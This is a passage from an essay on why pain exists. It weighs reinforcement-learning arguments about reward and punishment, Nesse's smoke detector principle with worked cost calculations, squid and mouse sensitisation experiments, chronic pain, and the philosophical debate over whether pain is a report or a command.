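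### Why not simply reward less?

If pain works by entering every plan as a cost, a smaller reward might seem able to do the same job. An animal could feel wonderful when it was unhurt and merely good when it was burnt. Tomasik's argument about adding a constant, mentioned earlier, bears on this, and the proof takes one line. Let an agent receive rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on over a fixed life of *T* steps. Adding a constant *c* to each of them gives

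Σ(*r*ₜ + *c*) = Σ*r*ₜ + *cT*

*T* is the same for every course of action, so *cT* is too. Whichever course had the highest total before still has it.

The proof fails if the agent can end the episode early. For example, a robot has ten minutes left in a hot room and receives a penalty of 1 for each minute. It can instead spend the first minute pressing an off switch, which carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode.

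| Course of action | Minutes | Total reward | Total with 2 added per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 10 | −10 | +10 |
| Press the off switch | 1 | −5 | −3 |

An agent that receives only punishments gains by finishing early. With the original rewards, the robot does best to switch itself off. Adding any constant above 5/9, such as 2, to every minute's reward makes it better to stay, because the robot collects the constant ten times if it stays and only once if it switches off.

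Even over a fixed lifespan, adding a constant to every reward can matter to an animal that is still learning, because negative rewards encourage exploration. Suppose one path gives a reward of −3 and another gives −1. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with a value of 0 for both, always takes the path with the higher value, and happens to try the worse one first. That path's value drops to −1.5, so the learner switches to the other. The other path's value never falls below −1, so the learner stays there. Now add 5 to both rewards, which makes them 2 and 4. The first trip along the worse path raises its value to 1. This is higher than the untried path's 0, so the learner takes the worse path for the rest of its life. Real animals explore more than this learner, but punishment can still drive them away from a bad option before they know of a better one.

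Rewarding the escape from injury would cause a different problem, because an agent rewarded for repairing injuries would injure itself to repair them. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* repeats this point from Tomasik, who took it from the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert. If a burn counts as 0 and pulling the hand out of the fire as +10, doing this ten times earns 100, but if the burn counts as −10, the total is 0.

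So there are reasons for punishment in particular, but Branwen's own argument requires only a penalty that the planner cannot cancel at will, which could be a reduction in reward. Making a punishment severe would not be enough if the planner could still cancel it.

### Free choice and competing plans

Branwen thinks that pain that hurts would be pointless for an amoeba with no real choices, and perhaps also for a superintelligent machine that planned every movement without error. In *Why it hurts*, Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) develop a similar idea about simple organisms into a hypothesis about which animals feel pain. An organism that follows fixed rules of the form "in state S, do X" can protect itself without pain, however complicated the rules are. The bacterium *E. coli* uses such rules to switch between swimming and tumbling. Fixed rules can even make an organism more sensitive after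 repeated injury.

Farnsworth and Elwood argue that pain becomes useful when an animal predicts the results of several possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. The animal then needs a common scale for comparing an injury with a meal or a predator. Pain gives the injury a high priority but still lets the animal attend to something more urgent. They call such a choice free, though not random, because it depends on the animal's own evaluation and no rule has fixed it in advance.

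They propose testing animals with new experiences that force a trade-off and in which following a fixed rule would probably lead to the wrong response. They expect that all vertebrates feel pain, and find it plausible that crabs and their relatives, octopuses and their relatives, and at least some insects do too.

The hypothesis explains why an animal that makes choices needs a strong deterrent that it can compare with others. It explains less well why the animal has to feel that deterrent. A chess program also predicts the results of its moves and compares them on one scale, and few people think it suffers. Farnsworth and Elwood answer that pain is what it is like for an organism's model of itself to be in a certain state. That is a theory of consciousness. A successful trade-off experiment would support the claim about choice but would not settle whether this theory is right.

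Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, doubt that motivation or learning alone can explain why pain hurts, because a self-driving car can learn to avoid danger from a reward function, apparently without feeling anything. Their own explanation borrows from the biology of the peacock's tail, which is a reliable sign of quality because only a bird in good condition can bear the burden. They suggest that many processes in the brain compete for control of behaviour, each promoting one plan of action. To compete, each process must give up the same amount from a reserve that its past successes have built up. On their account, pain is the process of giving up that amount.

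Suppose each bid uses up 2 units of a process's reserve and a success returns 5. A process whose plan works half the time gains 0.5 per bid on average. If the plan works only one time in ten, the process loses 1.5 per bid on average, so a reserve of 10 lasts about seven bids. Overconfident plans therefore lose access to control, which keeps bids in line with how often plans work. In the paper's example, someone pushes through thorns to reach blackberries. Afterwards the brain compares the fruit with the damage and with its original confidence, and becomes more or less willing to persist next time.

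The proposal predicts that the loops connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions, carry a record of each process's reserve, separate from the signals for reward, and that pain runs this reserve down. Kolodny and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They also concede that wiring the brain to suppress failed plans directly might work just as well. They suggest that animals may at first have regulated their behaviour without felt pain, and that once a system had evolved in which pain drains the reserves used for bidding, it was unlikely to be lost.

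The proposal does not easily explain ordinary injuries, since someone lying still with a broken leg is in pain without any obvious contest between plans. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that pain first accompanied the bidding and later spread to all tissue damage, which would make the most familiar kind of pain a by-product. In Discover's *Why Does Pain Hurt?*, Edelman describes pain more broadly as the experience of some vital resource running down, whether the reserve for bidding or the body's own reserves. This version explains the broken leg, but not through bidding.

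Branwen argues that pain must depend on the state of the body, because otherwise it could not correct a plan that was damaging the body. In the proposal by Kolodny and colleagues, pain mainly tests confidence, which it could do without measuring damage at all.

### Soldiers and athletes

People often override pain. They go to the gym, hold still for a vaccination and, in extreme cases, saw off a trapped hand to save their lives. Branwen accepts this because, on his view, a plan can outweigh pain but cannot remove it. He argues that people cannot be trusted with the ability to turn pain off, and notes in support that they can starve themselves to death but cannot kill themselves by refusing to sleep or breathe.

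He adds that when the expected reward never comes, the continuing pain eventually makes the planner change its plan. That is plausible for a runner with a sore knee, who can reconsider every morning. But pain gives little protection when a single decision does the damage, or when the expected reward is enormous, since a pain of 10 makes little difference to a plan with an expected reward of 1,000.

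Bob Gross, a professional basketball player, had a badly injured ankle when his team asked him to start a game. Brand recounts that the team doctor injected a strong painkiller into his foot in three places. During the game a bone in the ankle broke with a snap that people heard throughout the arena. Gross felt nothing and ran up and down the court twice before he collapsed. The injury ended his career early. The injection removed Gross's pain, as disconnecting the wire did for Charles, and serious damage followed, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. However, one case does not show how often injected players come to harm.

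Wounded soldiers are harder for the view to explain. Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist, studied 215 casualties from the Anzio beachhead in the Second World War. Brand reports that only one in four of the seriously wounded asked for morphine, though it was freely available, and many said they felt no pain. In Beecher's civilian practice, 80% of patients recovering from surgery begged for morphine or similar drugs. Beecher thought the difference was due to what the wound meant to the patient. A soldier saw it as a sign that he had left the battlefield alive, while a civilian saw the operation as a calamity. The two groups must have differed in many other ways, and someone who refuses morphine may still be in pain. But if Beecher was right, what a man believed about his future changed how much a serious wound hurt. This is a problem for Branwen, because pain is a poor check on the planner's beliefs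 if those beliefs can change it.

In Branwen's defence, the soldiers' relief was involuntary, and a person can't produce relief like that just by resolving to go ahead with a plan. A nervous system could reduce pain in response to some beliefs about danger without letting the person reduce it by choice. But this makes the claim narrower than it first seemed. Beliefs can change pain more easily than decisions can, so someone who is sincerely but wrongly convinced that the danger has passed may feel less pain than the injury warrants.

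## Pain as an alarm set to sound too often

More often, people hurt when nothing is wrong or hurt more than their injury warrants. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that natural selection should produce this pattern. He calls his argument the smoke detector principle, because people keep smoke detectors even though burnt toast sets them off. He also applies it to vomiting, coughing, fever and anxiety.

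### Deriving the rule

Suppose an animal feels a twinge in its leg. Resting the leg costs *C*, mostly in lost feeding time, and prevents an injury that would cost *H*. The twinge comes before a real injury with probability *p*. An animal that rests pays *C* whether or not the threat was real, while an animal that carries on pays *pH* on average. Resting is better whenever *C* < *pH*, or

*p* > *C*/*H*

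Suppose *C* is 1 and *H* is 100, and take 100 twinges that each carry a 1% chance of injury. Resting every time means a loss of 100, and ignoring them all leads on average to one injury, which is also a loss of 100. If each twinge carries a 2% chance, the average loss from ignoring them all is 200, and the loss from resting is still 100. At 0.5%, the average loss from ignoring them is only 50. The animal should therefore rest whenever the chance of injury is above 1%, even though 99 out of 100 alarms at that threshold are false. The thorny plant described earlier was a more extreme case, because 199 of every 200 painful scratches did no lasting harm.

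*H* must include only the harm that the response prevents. If resting prevents only half the damage, *H* falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 2%. A response that does more harm than it prevents is never worthwhile, even when the danger is certain.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, describes a similar case in which an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing from a possible lion and 10,000 by staying when there is a lion. He concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is true only of responses to the quietest noise worth fleeing from, since louder noises also make the animal flee and more often come from a lion.

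An invented example shows the difference. An animal has 1,000 twinges in its life. Of these, 600 are barely noticeable, and 1 of those comes before a real injury. So do 5 of the 250 faint twinges, 10 of the 100 moderate ones and 25 of the 50 strong ones. *C* is still 1 and *H* is 100.

| Twinges that make the animal rest | Rests | False alarms | Injuries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 41 | 4,100 |
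| Strong | 50 | 25 | 16 | 1,650 |
| Moderate and strong | 150 | 115 | 6 | 750 |
| Faint, moderate and strong | 400 | 360 | 1 | 500 |
| All | 1,000 | 959 | 0 | 1,000 |

The animal does best if it rests for everything from a faint twinge upwards, although 90% of those rests are unnecessary. It is right about only 639 of its 1,000 twinges, whereas an animal that never rests is right about 959 but loses eight times as much. Pain can therefore predict injury poorly and still be very good for fitness, because fitness depends on how much harm the errors do, not on how many there are.

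Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives a fuller treatment that allows for overlap between the cues from dangerous and harmless events. If the two kinds of event are equally common and a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a response, about 37% of responses are false alarms. If a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm and only one cue in ten comes from a dangerous event, 89% are. Sharper senses help, but doubling the distance between the two kinds of cue only reduces the 89% to 65%. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his calculations.

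Pain also varies in strength, so the body has to settle how much to produce as well as when. For defences of this kind, Nesse uses an illustrative curve in which a defence of strength *L* has a total cost of

0.05*L* + 1/(*L* + 0.1)

The first term is the harm done by the defence itself, and the second is the harm that still gets through. A little pain is enough to stop most damaging movements, so each further increase prevents less harm than the one before. The total is lowest, at 0.44, when *L* is about 4.4. It rises to 0.75 if the defence is three units weaker, but only to 0.50 if it is three units stronger. The first rise is about five times the second, so a body that cannot set its pain exactly should err towards too much. The advice would be different for a defence that becomes dangerous at high levels, such as Nesse's example of fever, which can cause seizures.

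### When the threshold should move

The best threshold depends on the situation. Resting could kill an animal fleeing from a predator, so *C* is very large in that case, which fits the suppression of pain in severe danger described earlier.

The threshold should also depend on how common the danger is. Lozo, Aktipis and Alcock (2025), in *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*, apply the principle to infection:

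threshold = (harmless encounters ÷ encounters with pathogens) × (cost of needless pain ÷ cost of missing pain)

The body should respond with pain when the likelihood of a sensation during an infectious encounter, divided by its likelihood during a harmless one, exceeds the threshold. If harmless encounters are nine times as common as infectious ones, and failing to feel pain during infection does 100 times as much harm as needless pain, the threshold is 9 × 1/100 = 0.09. The body should then respond even to a sensation that is eleven times as likely in a harmless encounter as in an infectious one. If infectious encounters become as common as harmless ones, the threshold falls to 0.01, and much weaker evidence of infection is enough. Lozo and colleagues suggest that changes in sensitivity may also help hosts against microbes that suppress pain, several of which make substances resembling morphine.

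An injury can change several of these quantities at once, which is why Nesse and Schulkin think sensitisation can be adaptive. Sensitisation is a lasting increase in the response to noxious or harmless stimuli after injury or repeated pain. In the days after a wound, a light knock can reopen it, so the harm from a knock that would not hurt healthy skin may rise from, say, 100 to 500. With *C* at 1, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. An animal that keeps getting hurt also probably lives somewhere dangerous or has poor defences, and either is a reason to respond sooner.

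Nesse and Schulkin do not assume that sensitisation is always useful. In epilepsy, one seizure makes further seizures more likely, which they regard as a harmful by-product. Mild, repeated rubbing, by contrast, makes skin less sensitive as a callus forms. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether sensitisation is useful.

### Injured squid and hungry fish

Robyn Crook, Edgar Walters and colleagues published the most direct test in 2014, using longfin inshore squid. Crook, Lewis and colleagues had already found, in *Peripheral injury induces long-term sensitization of defensive responses* (2011), that for up to 48 hours after a minor arm injury, squid flee threats earlier than usual but hunt just as successfully. Walters, in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (2018), reports that the injured squid reacted more strongly to a touch anywhere on the body, not only near the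 wound. The largest change was in their response to the sight of an approaching object.

In the 2014 experiment, the researchers cut off the end of one arm in two groups of squid. One group first received an injection of magnesium chloride into that arm, which blocked all nerve activity there during the injury. Earlier work on squid with crushed fins had shown that this block prevents sensitisation. Two other groups kept their arms intact, one with the injection and one without.

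Six hours later, each squid spent 30 minutes in a large tank with black sea bass, a natural predator. The injection had worn off long before then, and it did not affect camouflage, escape or ink release in uninjured squid. Lee (2014) gives the size of each group in *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain*, and Walters gives the proportion that died.

| Group | Squid | Died |
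|---|---|---|
| Injured after anaesthetic | 16 | 81% |
| Injured without anaesthetic | 20 | 55% |
| Uninjured, with anaesthetic | 16 | 25% |
| Uninjured, without anaesthetic | 20 | 20% |

Human observers could see no difference in behaviour between injured and uninjured squid, but the fish picked out the injured ones. Without sensitisation, injury raised the death rate by 56 percentage points, from 25% to 81%. With sensitisation, it raised the rate by 35 points, from 20% to 55%. Sensitisation seems to have prevented more than a third of the extra deaths.

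The groups were small, and the percentages correspond to 13 deaths among the 16 injured squid given the anaesthetic and 11 among the 20 not given it. If sensitisation had no effect, a difference at least this large would have a probability of about 0.16, according to an exact test on those final counts alone. But Lozo and colleagues also report that sensitised squid fled from the fish at greater distances and defended themselves more, which would explain why more of them survived. Walters describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which electric shocks made small freshwater crustaceans shelter more, and goldfish then caught fewer of them.

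Even if the difference is real, the experiment measured only the benefit of sensitisation, not its drawbacks. Every squid shared its tank with a predator, so the danger was certain, and half an hour was too short for a cautious squid to miss much food or many chances to mate. In a safer sea, the same sensitisation might not benefit squid overall. The anaesthetic also blocked every signal from the wound, so the squid without it may have benefited from some lasting effect of those signals other than sensitisation. Nobody knows whether squid feel pain. The biologist Robert Elwood, who was not involved in the study, told Lee that the data were consistent with pain in squid but that the researchers had been careful not to claim it.

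Nerve activity in sensitised squid also carries little information about where the wound is. After researchers crushed one fin, nerve cells serving the uninjured fin became more sensitive too, and cells on both sides fired without any stimulus. Walters suggests that knowing the wound's location may matter less to squid than knowing that they are hurt and in a dangerous place. Octopuses, in contrast, hold an injured arm in their beaks and become more sensitive mainly around the wound.

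### Costs that nobody has measured

Outside experiments like this one, researchers rarely know *C* or *H*. Nesse says he could find no data on the distributions of dangerous and harmless cues for any biological defence. The harm from failing to respond is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on how many predators there are and how easily the animal could escape them.

This makes the principle easy to abuse, because any amount of pain can look like the best amount if *H* can take any value. If a mild sprain keeps somebody off their feet for a month, a defender can say that walking on a sprain must have been very dangerous for our ancestors. If the pain lasts two months, the defender can say the danger was twice as great.

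Nesse's own examples show that the rule can also be used to argue against an alarm when the relevant figures are available. Many towns ban parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the lost parking costs far more than the ban saves, and that towns would be safer if they put meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Nobody can yet make the same calculation for the pain of a sprained ankle.

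The principle is easier to test by looking at changes in pain, because researchers do not need the exact value of *H* to predict that pain should come more readily when a knock would do more damage, or less readily when stopping would be fatal. Nesse proposes giving animals graded doses of a toxin and measuring when they vomit or develop a fever. For pain, one could compare related species that face different numbers of predators after an injury. If the species in greater danger were not more sensitive, and no difference in the disadvantages of greater sensitivity explained this, that would be evidence against the principle. The safety of painkillers in many ordinary cases is weaker evidence. It suggests that much pain is unnecessary on a particular occasion, but both an optimal alarm and a badly adjusted one would produce unnecessary pain.

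### Pain that lasts for years

One in ten Americans reports severe chronic back pain, according to Nesse and Schulkin. A false alarm that lasts a minute does little harm, but someone whose pain lasts for years can lose work, sleep and friendships. Suppose protecting a sore back does 1 unit of harm a day and a new injury would do 100. A day of protection is worthwhile only if it prevents an injury whose chance of happening that day would otherwise be above 1%. Once the back has healed and that chance has fallen to 1 in 2,000, protection does twenty times as much harm as it prevents. Over three years it does about 1,095 units of harm, more than ten new injuries would.

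If the body cannot detect whether an injury has healed, it may be right to stay cautious for a while. But three years should be long enough to detect healing, and if the body never does, the fault may lie in how it learns.

*Differential behavioral response to predator odor in neuropathic pain in mice* (Natsi, Valkanou and colleagues, 2024) looks for a benefit in long-lasting pain. The researchers cut nerves in one hind leg of some mice, gave others a sham operation, and exposed both groups to fox urine several weeks later. Healthy mice explored at first and then became less active, while injured mice stayed active and spent 19% of their time near the smell, compared with 13% for the healthy ones. The researchers interpret this as vigilance. But the injured mice also reacted unusually to a spray of plain water and spent less time in the lit half of a box, a common sign of anxiety. The main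 fox-urine test had only six mice in each group and no predator, so it does not show that the vigilance would have helped them survive, and approaching the smell of a fox could equally well get a mouse killed.

Nesse and Schulkin suggest that chronic pain is a risk of having an adjustable alarm, and do not claim that it is useful. If pain lowers the threshold for pain, each episode makes the next more likely, and the process can escalate out of control.

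A simple calculation shows how sharply such a system can change. Suppose each painful episode leads on average to *g* further episodes before sensitivity returns to normal. One injury then produces a total of

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

episodes, as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *g* is 0.9, it is 10. If *g* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. Two people could differ only slightly in how much each episode sensitises them, yet one might recover slowly and the other not at all.

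Nesse describes panic attacks in similar terms. Most are false alarms, but the person reacts as if a predator had attacked, and this reaction lowers the threshold for the next attack. People who then stay at home have few chances to learn that going out is safe. He suggests that drugs blocking the attacks might also let the threshold rise again.

Nesse and Schulkin speculate that selection has produced further mechanisms to stop pain from escalating out of control, and that chronic pain may begin when these fail or when drugs disrupt them. They also point out that researchers know much less about how sensitisation ends than about how it starts. Their reply concedes a lot, because an alarm that has escalated out of control is no longer at its best setting. The remaining claim is that the ability to sensitise increases fitness on average, even if it leaves some individuals in pain for life.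 That could well be true, but it depends on how many individuals the process harms and how badly, and we lack those numbers too.

Walters (2012), in *Nociceptors as chronic drivers of pain and hyperreflexia after spinal cord injury*, offers a different explanation for chronic pain after spinal cord injury. A severe wound to the body can destroy many nerve endings. He proposes that nociceptors evolved to compensate by entering a highly active state, which may be permanent, when they detect a combination of signals that normally indicates such extensive damage. Spinal cord damage produces similar signals, so it may trigger the same lasting response even though the nerve endings are intact. This would explain why the pain persists without requiring a runaway process.

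Blocking the pain for a time and then stopping treatment should distinguish the two explanations. If each episode of pain causes the next, blocking pain for long enough should let sensitivity return to normal, and the relief should outlast the treatment. If the nociceptors have switched permanently, the pain should return when treatment stops.

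## Pain as an instruction and not a report

Calling a pain a false alarm assumes that pain can be true or false, and philosophers disagree about whether it can. Some think a pain in the ankle describes the ankle, much as sight describes a room, and can therefore be wrong. Others think it is more like an order, which can be foolish but not false. The answer affects what it would mean for pain to follow harm closely, because we judge a report by its accuracy and an order by its results.

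### A thermometer for damage

Tye, in *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, compares pain to the mercury in a thermometer. The height of the column represents the air temperature because it normally follows it, and pain represents tissue damage for the same reason. A baby can be in pain without having a concept of damage, just as a thermometer can represent temperature without having a concept of it. Different pains represent different kinds of damage. A twinge represents mild, brief damage, and an ache represents internal damage with vague borders. If a disturbance in the heart causes pain in the left arm, the pain is inaccurate, because nothing is wrong with the arm.

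Tye's view also solves an old puzzle. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is in the drawer. But if a pain is in a fingertip and the fingertip is in someone's mouth, the pain is not in the mouth. Tye explains that the pain is an experience that represents damage in the fingertip, and putting the finger in the mouth doesn't make the pain represent damage to the mouth.

Representing damage does not by itself explain why pain is unpleasant, so Tye adds that a normal pain also represents the damage as bad, meaning apt to harm. He and Brian Cutter later made this more exact, in definitions that Martínez quotes in *Tye's new take on pain*. On their account, a pain represents that a disturbance of type *d* is present at place *l* in the body, and that *d* is bad for the subject to degree *x*. They combine this with a tracking theory of content, on which a state represents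 that *p* if, under optimal conditions, the subject is in that state exactly when *p* is true, and because *p* is true. Optimal conditions are those in which the system evolved by natural selection to operate.

The word "because" in Cutter and Tye's definition creates a problem. In a comment on Martínez's post, the philosopher Adam Pautz imagines that all red things happen to be radioactive, and that someone builds a detector that beeps at red things. If we remove the radioactivity from a red object, the detector still beeps, so it beeps because the object is red. Similarly, a cut that happened to be harmless would hurt as much as a dangerous one. By Cutter and Tye's definition, then, pain seems to represent the damage but not its badness. The same is true of any proxy, because the target explains why the detector exists but not why it responds on a given occasion.

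Martínez's own objection is about patients on morphine who feel pain but don't mind it. According to Cutter and Tye, such a patient's experience is right about the damage but wrong about how bad it is. This would require the patient to be in optimal conditions for detecting damage but not for detecting how bad it is. Martínez doubts that the two sets of conditions can differ, since cuts were nearly always bad for animals when the ability to detect them evolved.

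### An order to protect

Klein, in *Imperativism* (2015), a series of posts about his book on pain, argues that pain describes nothing at all. Someone who hears "Shut the door!" can obey or disobey, but the order is neither true nor false. Klein thinks every pain has the form

Keep *B* from *E* (with priority *P*)!

*B* is a part of the body, *E* is a type of action, and *P* is the order's priority relative to other concerns, which accounts for the pain's intensity. A sprained ankle produces an order to keep the ankle from bearing weight, and a burnt arm produces one to keep a patch of skin from contact. An order can still mislead by resting on a false assumption, as "Close the door!" does in a room without a door. Klein thinks pain in a missing limb misleads in the same way.

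Martínez (2011), in *Imperative content and the painfulness of pain*, uses commands more narrowly, to explain why pain is unpleasant. Klein separates the command from the unpleasantness, and in *What the Body Commands* he describes suffering as a response to pain rather than a feature of it. David Bain reports in his review of the book that Klein tentatively explains this response as a second command, which people give themselves, not to have the pain. If Klein is right, the urge to protect an injury could occur without the awfulness of having it, and evolution might have produced only the urge.

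Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, support the view with a signalling game, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on it, and both do well if the action suits the state. Here the sender and receiver are parts of one body. Roughly, a signal is a command if many different states produce it but one kind of action suits them all, and a report if one kind of state produces it but the best action depends on the circumstances. Suppose an ankle pain has four equally likely causes: a torn ligament, a bruise, an infection and tiredness. The walker has a one in four chance of guessing the cause, but resting the ankle is right in every case. The sight of a river, by contrast, leaves little doubt about what is there, but the best response may be to drink, swim or turn back.

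The result depends on how one counts causes. Tye can group the ligament, the bruise and the infection as damage, so that three of the four causes count as the same one. A signal with one cause and one best response can be described equally well as a report or an instruction. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, a mathematical study of these games, argues that the meaning of their signals is unclear enough to need further investigation.

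The strength of pain is also hard to explain if pain is an instruction. Pautz points to evidence that people can sensibly judge one pain to be twice as strong as another, and asks what it would mean for an instruction to be twice as strong. Klein replies that the body may need only a ranking, since an animal that is hungry and thirsty just has to know which need to meet first. But a ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an animal can either accept a certain ache or take a 25% risk of a burn. The risk is worth taking only if the burn is less than four times as bad as the ache, so the animal needs to know more than which is worse. Klein allows that *P* could assign amounts instead of ranks, which an animal that takes risks would need.

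A reader of another of Klein's *Imperativism* posts objects that a soldier who decides a commander has no authority loses the motivation to obey, but a man limping away from a wolf can't reason himself out of the limp. Pain then seems more like being pushed from a plane than being ordered to jump. Klein answers that the body has authority because people care about their bodies, and that this care doesn't depend on reasoning and can't easily be reasoned away. That would also explain why a planner can't cancel pain by deciding that it is unwarranted.

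His answer implies that people who feel pain without any urge to act on it have also stopped caring about other threats to their bodies, which doctors could check. In *The Imperative View of Pain*, Bain draws the opposite lesson from cases in which pain occurs without its usual effects, and argues that pain cannot be only a command. Coninx (2020), in *Pain experiences and their link to action*, argues that imperativists have found no command that is both necessary and sufficient for pain.

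### Turning the signal down

Casser, in *The Function of Pain*, argues against the report view on biological grounds. The brain receives signals from injured tissue, but it also sends signals down to the spinal cord that weaken or strengthen the incoming ones, which physiologists call descending control. Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall made such adjustments central to pain science with their gate control theory of 1965. The best-known route starts in regions such as the hypothalamus and runs to the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain. From there it passes through the rostral ventromedial medulla, in the brainstem, to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. The body's own opioids act along this route.

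Descending control is the main explanation for stress-induced analgesia, the loss of pain under threat. Besides Beecher's wounded soldiers, Casser describes a 1978 study by Carlen and colleagues of Israeli soldiers who lost limbs in the Yom Kippur War. Most said the injury was painless at first, and for some the pain took up to nine hours to begin. They were not in shock; they knew what had happened, and some were angry or felt guilty about letting their comrades down. Civilians have similar experiences. A machine shop foreman felt nothing when he lost a foot in an accident, and remarked that he would have to cancel his holiday.

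Casser asks why a system for reporting damage would block reports of it. He considers this a stronger objection than the frequent mismatch between pain and injury, since an organ can have a function and perform it badly. Tye had replied that the nervous system controls how much information gets through, as when joggers feel less pain in beautiful surroundings. Casser first strengthens this reply by pointing out that all the senses discard information. For example, people do not taste their own saliva, and if they stare at one point in a picture for long enough, the rest fades. He then rejects the reply because these are filters, which remove old or irrelevant information, while a wounded soldier's nervous system blocks information that is both new and important, so he may fight on without knowing that he is hurt. Casser calls this a gate and knows of no other sense that has one.

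Sleep might be an exception, because sleepers miss new and important sounds, yet nobody concludes that hearing isn't for informing us. Casser could answer that sleep dulls all the senses together. Seymour poses a more serious difficulty by giving a reason why the body might block information that it would be better off keeping. Inborn reactions to injury start from connections in the spinal cord and brainstem. To stop them, the body has to suppress the incoming signals at the dorsal horn or soon after, and it may not be able to do this without also weakening what reaches the brain. A soldier running on a broken leg needs the leg not to pull up at every step, and his ignorance of the injury may be a side effect of keeping it moving. If so, pain could still be for informing him, and the gate shows only that something else mattered more at that moment.

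Casser also considers whether selection first favoured pain because it informed animals, even if pain now does something else. Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to show, since nobody knows when pain began. Biologists have found mechanisms that damp nociception in mammals, birds, amphibians, fish and arthropods, and some of these may be half a billion years old. Casser infers that informing animals was probably never pain's main function, though he admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. It concerns nociception, and felt pain could have appeared much later.

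The argument does most damage to the tracking theory. Cutter and Tye hold that pain represents whatever it tracks in the conditions it evolved for. If the gate also evolved by selection, those conditions include emergencies, in which pain does not track damage. Cutter and Tye would need a reason to exclude them. But none of this shows that pain is a command. A clock set ten minutes fast to prevent missed trains is meant to control behaviour, but it still shows a time, though the wrong one. Pain could likewise serve to control behaviour and still represent damage, sometimes wrongly. Casser himself warns imperativists that they too must defend their assumptions about what pain is for.

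### A signal set for control

Seymour gives several reasons for the nervous system to turn pain up and down. One would apply even if pain only measured a stimulus, as a thermometer measures temperature. Nociceptors are noisy, so the brain can estimate the stimulus better by combining their signals with what it expects. If past experience suggests a heat of 4 on a ten-point scale, the nociceptors indicate 8, and both are equally reliable, the best estimate is 6.

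Seymour's other reasons make sense only if the function of pain is to control behavior. A pain that predicts more pain should be more aversive than one that predicts food. Pain should fall when the reaction to it would interfere with a more important goal. It should also change with how much there is to learn. An animal learns what to avoid from brief pain, so such pain should hurt more when the animal is uncertain, can act on the lesson and will have many chances to use it. Long-lasting pain after an injury encourages rest and dulls attention, so it should ease when the animal has more to learn about what brings relief. Seymour concludes that we shouldn't describe pain as modulated, since that suggests an accurate reading that the brain later alters.

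This reward signal differs slightly from Klein's order. A reward of −10 marks an outcome as bad without specifying what to do instead, while Klein's formula specifies what to do but contains no rule for learning.

### Searching for relief

Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018), in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, tested the prediction about long-lasting pain. They attached a device to the left arms of 19 volunteers and kept it at about 44°C, hot enough to hurt continuously, while they scanned the volunteers' brains. On each trial a volunteer saw one of two pictures and pressed a left or right button, which could bring relief by cooling the device by 13°C for four seconds. With one picture, one button brought relief 80% of the time and the other 20%. With the other picture, the chances were 60% and 40%. In other sessions the same people received the same sequences of pictures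 and relief without control over them.

The researchers measured how much a volunteer still had to learn by a quantity called associability, a running average of the size of recent surprises. Let *v* be the relief that a picture predicts, δ the prediction error and *A* the associability. A standard version of the model updates two numbers after each trial:

*v* becomes *v* + κ*A*δ

*A* becomes (1 − η)*A* + η|δ|

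κ and η are constants, and both were close to 0.5 in the first experiment. If relief counts as 1 and a volunteer starts with *v* = 0 and *A* = 1, the first relief is a complete surprise. It raises *v* to 0.5 and leaves *A* at 1. A second relief raises *v* to 0.75 and lowers *A* to 0.75, and a third brings them to 0.84 and 0.5. Learning slows as relief becomes predictable. If relief then fails to come, *A* rises again to 0.67.

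In the sessions with control, volunteers rated their pain lower when associability was higher, although the heat had not changed. The average correlation was −0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in their ranked ratings, and was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). The correlation was weaker and not significant in the sessions without control, but the difference between the two kinds of session was not significant either, so the effect may not depend on control. Average pain was about the same with control (6.97) as without it (6.91).

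The volunteers had rated their pain only after relief didn't come, so disappointment might have affected the ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 23 new people, who gave their ratings before the outcome. They chose among three pictures whose chances of bringing relief drifted between 20% and 80%, so there was always something to learn. Volunteers again reported less pain when associability was higher (*p* = 0.015), with the time since the last relief accounted for. Associability also explained the ratings better than two other measures of uncertainty and surprise.

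In both experiments, activity in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex varied with associability while volunteers made choices. This region near the front of the brain is rich in opioid receptors and connects to the periaqueductal grey, so it could plausibly control the descending route, but neither experiment involved stimulating or blocking it. Activity in the dorsal putamen, a structure deep in the brain, followed the prediction errors that volunteers used to learn which action brought relief.

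Associability is also an imperfect measure of how much there is to learn. The researchers acknowledge that if relief came at random forever, *A* would stay high even though there was nothing left to learn. They regard associability as a mathematical version of attention, so the result could simply mean that attending to possible relief reduces pain. Tye could accept that as easily as he accepts the case of the joggers.

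### Accurate or useful

An instruction can be bad to follow but not false, so if pain is an instruction, its fidelity has to be judged by how useful it is to follow, rather than by how accurately it reports harm. By the alarm rule, a twinge with a 2% chance of injury is worth following if the injury would do 100 times as much harm as resting, even though 98 in 100 such twinges are false as reports of injury.

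| Case | As a report of damage | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A twinge with a 2% chance of injury | Usually false | Worth following |
| The prick of a vaccination | True | Bad advice |
| A healed back that hurts on bending | False | Bad advice |
| No pain while fleeing on a torn leg | Misses real damage | Rightly absent |

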